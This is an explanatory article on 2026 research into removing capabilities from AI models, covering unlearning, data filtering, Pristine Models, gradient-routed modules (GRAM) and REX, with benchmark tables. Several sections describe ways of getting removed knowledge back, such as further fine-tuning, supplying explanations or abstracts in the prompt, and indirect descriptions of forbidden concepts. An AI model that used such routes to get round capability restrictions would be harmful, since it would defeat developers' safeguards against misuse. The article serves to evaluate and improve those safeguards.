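*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) offers direct evidence that unlearning does more damage to other knowledge when that knowledge is entangled with what is being removed. The experiment used six small language models trained on the same Wikipedia text, with biology separated from other knowledge to different degrees. For the same amount of biology removed, damage to other knowledge was about four times lower in the best-separated models with two unlearning methods, and 1.3 times lower with a third. Ordinary training doesn't separate knowledge this way, but a developer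 who plans ahead can keep some capabilities in parts of the model that can later be switched off.

Some of the collateral damage from unlearning occurs because the same facts can be both useful and dangerous. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) notes that facts that help people develop vaccines also make biological threats easier to create. The paper therefore proposes marking such knowledge inside the model instead of erasing it, so that the model can refuse dangerous questions. Its method kept 93% of the starting model's MMLU score. Marking preserves the knowledge for legitimate use, but because it is designed to suppress the knowledge rather than remove it, it offers less protection against misuse of open weights.

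Developers can take a more radical approach when a product has a narrow purpose. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) has the developer specify only what to keep, instead of what to remove. The method trains the model on that material while pushing its predictions on everything else towards pure chance. A furniture retailer could use it to remove a chatbot's knowledge of virology without having to define what counts as virology. The method would not suit a general assistant.

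### Why removal and prevention are different goals

Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. They define removal strictly, as eliminating the influence of particular training data. For a large generator, the only certain way to do this is to train a new model without that data. They count nearly everything else, including retraining a finished model's weights, as output suppression. By that definition, ELM and RMU are suppression methods, and the recovery tests suggest that the label fits.

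Removing the influence of training data and preventing a model from producing certain content are separate goals, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. For example, a new model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spider-Man might still draw him, much as CommonCanvas drew Mickey Mouse. A developer could instead retrain an existing model until it no longer draws him, but its weights might still contain traces of the copyrighted pictures, so this would not satisfy a law that required their removal.

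Someone who never agreed to the use of their phone number may want it removed from the training data whether or not a chatbot ever prints it. A model trained without the number could still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

It is hard to draw a boundary around dangerous knowledge. Bogen and colleagues observe that high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but removing all of it would be excessive. Editing a model also cannot control what people do with a harmless answer. Bogen and colleagues would rather regulators assess whether a developer made reasonable efforts than demand perfect results.

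The argument refutes promises of certainty, but a developer may only need to make misuse harder. *Deep Ignorance* shows that leaving a well-defined body of facts out of the training data can do that quite durably. Bogen and colleagues also doubted that unlearning techniques would improve much soon. The largest gains since then have come from changing the original training, which doesn't help with existing models or, as Rajan and colleagues note, with restrictions that emerge later.

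### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Even perfect removal would leave another way in. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, start from the fact that language models can use information in a prompt that was never in their training data. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning and $X$ a request about the removed subject, a suitable explanation $e$ may be enough to make

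$$\hat{M}(e, X) \approx M(X)$$

Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model made to unlearn the concept of a tiger, which it represents as a big, striped cat. After unlearning, the model still has the concepts "big", "striped" and "cat", and it needs the first two to recognise zebras. A user can therefore describe a tiger in these words and ask about it as before. Removing these concepts too would damage the model's answers about zebras. A model never trained on data about tigers would have the same weakness, so better unlearning cannot fix it. They conclude that developers will still have to filter prompts and answers.

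The paper contains no experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues tested the point on their filtered models. They wrote 1,000 biology questions and paired each with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did poorly on the questions alone but well when given the abstracts. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed even with the abstracts, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination withstood both further training and supplied text.

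The argument is strongest when what is missing is facts or instructions, which fit on a page. But the user must already have that page, so the model adds less. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that if a model with search tools can find the text online, so can a person. That reply is incomplete because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, a model can also explain a document that its reader would not understand alone.

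A skill is harder to supply in a prompt than a fact. Nobody can make a model good at competition mathematics by describing how good mathematicians think, and Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions alone are not enough for some tasks. Similarly, Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not draw the Pokémon Sprigatito from written descriptions. Removing a complex skill could therefore be much harder to reverse through prompting than removing a list of facts. Prompts will probably be able to supply more over time, since newer models accept whole books as prompts, and image editors such as FLUX.2 accept pictures of the person or character a developer might want to exclude.

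This gap remains in models with open weights, but it could be useful in a hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without dual-use knowledge and keeping that knowledge in a separate database that the model could consult only for users the service trusts. A vaccine researcher and an anonymous user could then get different answers from the same weights.

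## Pristine Models and GRAM: capabilities kept in detachable parts

Two designs from 2026, Pristine Models for images and GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) for text, use training to prepare for the later removal of capabilities, whereas erasure and unlearning start from a finished network. The model still learns from the restricted material, but much of what it learns there goes into a part that the developer can detach.

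### Splitting the prompt

Rajan and colleagues wanted a model to learn about light and shadow from a photograph of a rifle, but to store what it learned about the rifle itself in a removable part. They gave each attention layer, where the prompt influences the picture, three branches with separate weights: safe, unsafe and shared.

A language model splits every training caption in two. "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "an assault rifle", which goes to the unsafe branch, and "a dark object resting on sand", which goes to the shared branch. If the picture shows a permitted subject, such as a dog, its name goes to the safe branch instead. Each layer then adds the contributions of two branches to the unfinished picture $x$:

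$$x \leftarrow x + \Delta x_{\text{shared}} + \Delta x_{\text{mode}}$$

Here "mode" is safe or unsafe, depending on the picture's label. The training loss stays the same. After training, the developer discards the unsafe branch.

A toy experiment with handwritten digits shows the intended effect. The team treated 0 to 4 as safe and 5 to 9 as unsafe. In the training data, the safe digits were all thin, while the unsafe ones were thin or thick. For a thick 9, the unsafe branch received the caption "a digit 9" and the shared branch received "a thick digit", so the shared branch learned about thickness from digits the finished model was not supposed to draw. Without the unsafe branch, the model could draw a thick 4, which it had never seen, but not a 9. A model trained only on the safe digits would have had no thick ones to learn from.

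### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Rajan and colleagues treated 131 classes as safe, nearly all of them dogs and their wild relatives, and the other 869, including daisies and garbage trucks, as forbidden. They trained one model on everything, one on the safe classes only, and one with the three branches. They also applied erasure methods to the model trained on everything. These included Unified Concept Editing and two newer methods for erasing many concepts, SPEED and ScaPre. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the requested class, and two measures of quality for the safe classes. VQAScore measures how well a picture matches its whole prompt.

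| Model | Safe classes recognised | Forbidden classes recognised | FID (lower is better) | VQAScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 82% | 67% | 7.9 | 0.68 |
| Safe data only | 80% | 2% | 10.7 | 0.48 |
| Pristine | 81% | 0% | 8.4 | 0.63 |
| Full data, then Unified Concept Editing | 79% | 7% | 12.4 | 0.31 |
| Full data, then SPEED | 82% | 24% | – | – |
| Full data, then ScaPre | 66% | 30% | – | – |

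Pristine came close to the full-data model in quality and matched the safe-only model in blocking forbidden classes. Prompts that described a forbidden class without naming it, such as a small red beetle with black spots for a ladybird, worked 2.8% of the time on both Pristine and the safe-only model, compared with 32% on the full-data model.

The comparison puts the erasure methods at a disadvantage because they had to remove 869 of the 1,000 classes at once, and Unified Concept Editing had already failed on shorter lists of artists. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Pristine would compare with an edit that removes only nudity.

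Dogs are also easy to separate from trucks. When the team instead chose 150 safe classes at random, it allowed some dog breeds and forbade others. On a newer architecture, the classifier recognised the requested safe class in 39% of Pristine's pictures, compared with 57% for the full-data model and 25% for the safe-only one. Pristine still beat filtering, but lost much more of the full model's ability than in the dog experiment.

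Rajan and colleagues also tested whether the separation had to happen from the start. They gave the finished full-data model the new attention layers and retrained it on all the data. It then drew no recognisable forbidden classes and got 86% of the safe ones right, compared with 91% for a Pristine model of the same architecture. By this measure, separating the concepts late worked nearly as well. But the retrained model's pictures for forbidden prompts still looked more like real pictures of those classes than the Pristine model's did, and retraining on the whole dataset takes far more computation than an ordinary erasure.

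### A larger dataset

The team then used CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web pictures. They restricted 11 categories, including children, guns, fictional characters and famous artworks. They also included harmless categories, such as dogs and jeans, to test whether the method works on any concept. An AI model labelled about 38% of the pictures as containing at least one of the 11 categories.

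Web pictures often have no single main subject, so this version has only a shared branch and an unsafe branch. For a caption about the Joker holding a handgun, the unsafe branch receives a list of identities, and the shared branch receives a description of one numbered object holding another. The shared branch receives captions of safe pictures in full. Once the developer has removed the unsafe branch, the shared branch also receives users' prompts in full, so this version needs no extra computation when in use.

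| Model | Restricted concept appeared when requested | DPG-Bench (higher is better) | PRISM-Bench (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 56.4% | 84.2 | 5.59 |
| Pristine | 13.3% | 82.3 | 5.02 |
| Safe data only | 5.9% | 79.3 | 4.79 |

DPG-Bench and PRISM-Bench measure how well a model follows safe prompts. Pristine recovered about 60% of the quality lost to filtering on DPG-Bench, but only about 30% on PRISM-Bench. However, it also produced restricted concepts more than twice as often as the safe-only model, which was trained on the filtered data. If every attempt had the average chance of success, a user would need 4 attempts with the full-data model, about 21 with Pristine and 50 with the safe-only model to have a 95% chance of getting a restricted picture.

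All the prompts in this test asked for the restricted concept directly. Rajan and colleagues did not repeat the test with indirect descriptions on CC12M, although the prompt "videogame, plumber" produced Mario in other generators. For a character such as Batman, they aim to suppress the recognisable combination of mask, cape and suit while keeping each feature available, so describing the character in detail is an obvious way to try to bring the combination back.

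### Gradient routing

Pristine Models depends on captions that a program can split into subject and scene. Ordinary text has no captions, so researchers separate knowledge in language models by controlling which weights each document can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues named this technique in *Gradient Routing* (2024).

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change for each one. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form, the update of a weight $\theta_j$ after a training example $z$ is

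$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(z)\, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $L$ the loss and $m_j(z)$ the mask, usually 0 or 1. If $z$ is a virology paper, the developer can set the mask to 1 for weights reserved for virology and 0 for all others. The rest of the network still helps to process the paper but learns nothing from it.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. They routed digits 0 to 4 to one half of those 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A second network, given only the half for 5 to 9, could redraw those digits but produced nearly the same blur for each digit from 0 to 4.

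The technique can also isolate unlabelled material. In a language model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one position in the network's internal signal. After training, the words most closely tied to that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption, meaning that once part of a network specialises in a subject, related examples tend to train that part too.

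In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a capability leaks outside the weights reserved for it. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, routed the Spanish to reserved weights, and deliberately left some of it unlabelled. With 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the model without its reserved weights was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

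They also trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. After unlearning with RMU, 13 million were enough. Their method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability.

### How GRAM trains its modules

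Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. The work came from the company AE Studio, with collaborators at Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of a language model, beside the large block that all text passes through. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are switched on:

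$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

$E_1$ is the large block, which is always on, and $m_i$ is 1 or 0 for each of the other modules. The large block and the rest of the ordinary network form the core.

When the model trains on a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module process it together. The batch always updates the module but updates the core only half the time. General text always updates the core. In a fifth of the general batches, a randomly chosen module is also switched on and updated, so that the core learns to work with or without a module.

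The core therefore learns some virology by design. In a smaller experiment, Roland and colleagues varied how often restricted text could update the core. Letting it do so every time improved the core's general ability, but the core also retained much more knowledge of the restricted subjects after the modules were removed. A developer therefore has to choose between cleaner removal and a better general model.

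### Measuring what a module holds

Roland and colleagues express results as a compute ratio. For each subject, they record how the loss of an ordinary model, trained on everything, falls during training. They then look up the point at which that model had the same loss as the model under test:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\text{training steps the ordinary model needs to reach the tested model's loss}}{\text{training steps the ordinary model needs to reach its own final loss}}$$

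A ratio of 1 means the tested model performs as well on the subject as the ordinary one. At 0.6, it performs as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Because loss falls slowly late in training, small differences in loss produce large differences in this ratio. If loss is proportional to $s^{-0.1}$, where $s$ is the number of steps, a loss 5% higher gives a ratio of $1.05^{-10}$, or about 0.61. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the model fails 40% of questions, and Roland and colleagues did not test it with questions.

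The first experiment used simple stories on 48 topics, four of which were removable. The table compares GRAM with three alternatives: separate models trained on filtered data, an unlearning method called MaxEnt, and a model trained only on stories about the other 44 topics, with a low-rank adapter attached for each removable topic.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after further training |
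|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story. GRAM matched the filtered models almost exactly. A little further training on the removed topics restored nearly all of the unlearned model's ability, but had less effect on GRAM.

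### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again performed about as well as separately filtered models on both the subjects it kept and those it removed. Turning up the virology module gradually raised the virology ratio to about 0.98 and left general ability unchanged.

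Further training again reversed most of the effect of unlearning, while GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did. But this attack was mild, using about half a million tokens per subject, just over 1% of the module's training data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attack to restore part of the knowledge, as it would in a filtered model.

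The team repeated the experiment at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. The larger the model, the less of the removed subjects remained by this measure, for both GRAM and filtering. This is probably because small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while large ones also learn specialised facts found only in the restricted text. The trend is encouraging, although the team trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes. GRAM's score for the virology it kept was also unexpectedly high at 5 billion weights, which the team attributes to having changed how batches were combined during training.

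How much compute GRAM saves depends on how many versions of a model a developer wants. A developer who relies on filtering has to train five times to offer one model without any of the four subjects and four models with one subject each. General text makes up 99% of the data, so each run takes nearly as much compute as the first. GRAM needs one run, a fivefold saving, and its four modules can be combined in 16 ways. A developer who wants only one restricted model saves nothing, because filtering also takes one run.

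The adapters took as little compute to train and performed about as well in the main experiment. GRAM's clearest advantages over them came in two harder tests. With all four modules on, GRAM performed as well on virology as with the virology module alone, while the adapters interfered with one another. When the team hid half the labels, GRAM's ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both adapters and filtering, which treated the unlabelled virology as general text.

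Rajan and colleagues tried a GRAM-style design for images, with a separate block for forbidden pictures but no split prompts. It drew recognisable images of 85% of the safe ImageNet classes, compared with 91% for Pristine, and removed the forbidden classes less cleanly.

### Least privilege

GRAM's developers justify removal with a rule from computer security called least privilege, which holds that a user or program should have only the access its task requires. A payroll clerk can open salary records but not the company's source code, even if the clerk is trusted. By the same rule, a language model used for customer service should not contain knowledge of virology, which its task does not require and an attacker might exploit.

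Under least privilege, a provider gives different users different versions of a model, which addresses the usual objection to removal, that somebody needs the capability. In Anthropic's example, a vetted biosecurity laboratory gets a model that can discuss advanced virology, while other users get a version without that ability. A provider could also vary filters by account, but a clever prompt may get past a filter and reach knowledge that is still in the model. Turning off the virology module leaves much less of that knowledge for a prompt to reach.

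The rule still depends on the provider knowing who its users are. A dishonest laboratory employee or someone who steals the laboratory's password can also get the module. Users can also paste a missing explanation into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect models with separated knowledge to be as vulnerable to this as filtered ones. A module can't separate the useful and dangerous applications of the same fact, so the provider can only decide which users get the module.

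For images, a detachable part could suit capabilities that a company may sell only under licence, such as drawing the Disney characters in Sora. The published version of Pristine Models can't detach one character at a time, because it puts guns, children and Batman in the same branch.

Anthropic calls the GRAM results preliminary. It has not used the method in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

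### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Both designs require training a model from scratch, so neither works on existing models. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to add detachable parts to mixture-of-experts models that were already trained. Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that are more active on hazardous text than on ordinary text. It then trains the new experts only on hazardous text and the old ones only on ordinary text, with extra loss terms that teach the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a light version of RMU to suppress any hazardous capability that remains.

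This reduced the score of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5 on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 83.2% to 32.4%. Its MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly because it did worse on biology and health questions. Putting the new experts back raised the biosecurity score to 80.8%, so they held the knowledge or at least what the model needed to access it.

The team then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material left out.

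| Qwen3.5, biosecurity questions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, new experts put back for the fine-tuning and then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the rise to only 42.8%, but only somebody who has the deleted experts can fine-tune a model that way. The result is good for a developer that wants to finish training a model before release. The last row applies to someone who downloads the public version, and there about 60% of the lost score came back without any attempt to restore it.

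The 63.0% is also almost identical to the 62.9% the model scored after its experts were deleted but before RMU. On a second model, Intern-S2, the corresponding scores were 64.6% and 64.3%. Fine-tuning apparently undid RMU's suppression on these two models, but not the deletion. On a third, Gemma 4, some of the suppression lasted.

### What separation needs, and what it leaves

Pristine Models and GRAM require a list of restricted subjects before training starts, as well as labels for the data, whereas erasure can begin after a problem is discovered. A character that becomes famous next year won't be on the list, so Rajan and colleagues expect developers to keep using erasure and filters for problems they didn't foresee. Gradient routing can work with some labels missing, but someone still has to label enough examples for a module to specialise.

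Separation also requires training on the restricted material, which developers must sometimes avoid. It is illegal to collect CSAM, even to train a detachable branch. A court that regards training on songs or pictures as infringement would probably not be satisfied if the developer later removed a module. Pristine Models deliberately keeps part of what it learned from restricted pictures, so it does not meet Bogen and colleagues' strict definition of removal.

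A company that publishes its model's weights would have to leave out the detachable part, since anyone who has it can switch it on. The remaining model may still be easy to retrain. Rajan and colleagues report no fine-tuning test, and their shared branch learned to draw scenes that contained guns and cartoon characters, though without being given their names. Teaching it the missing concepts could therefore be easier than teaching them to a model trained only on safe pictures.

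The models are also small. The three-branch version of Pristine has about 420 million weights, compared with 32 billion for FLUX.2 dev, and the largest GRAM model tested has 5 billion. Roland and colleagues don't know how the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot would affect the separation. The REX results suggest keeping the modules attached during that training and removing them only at the end.
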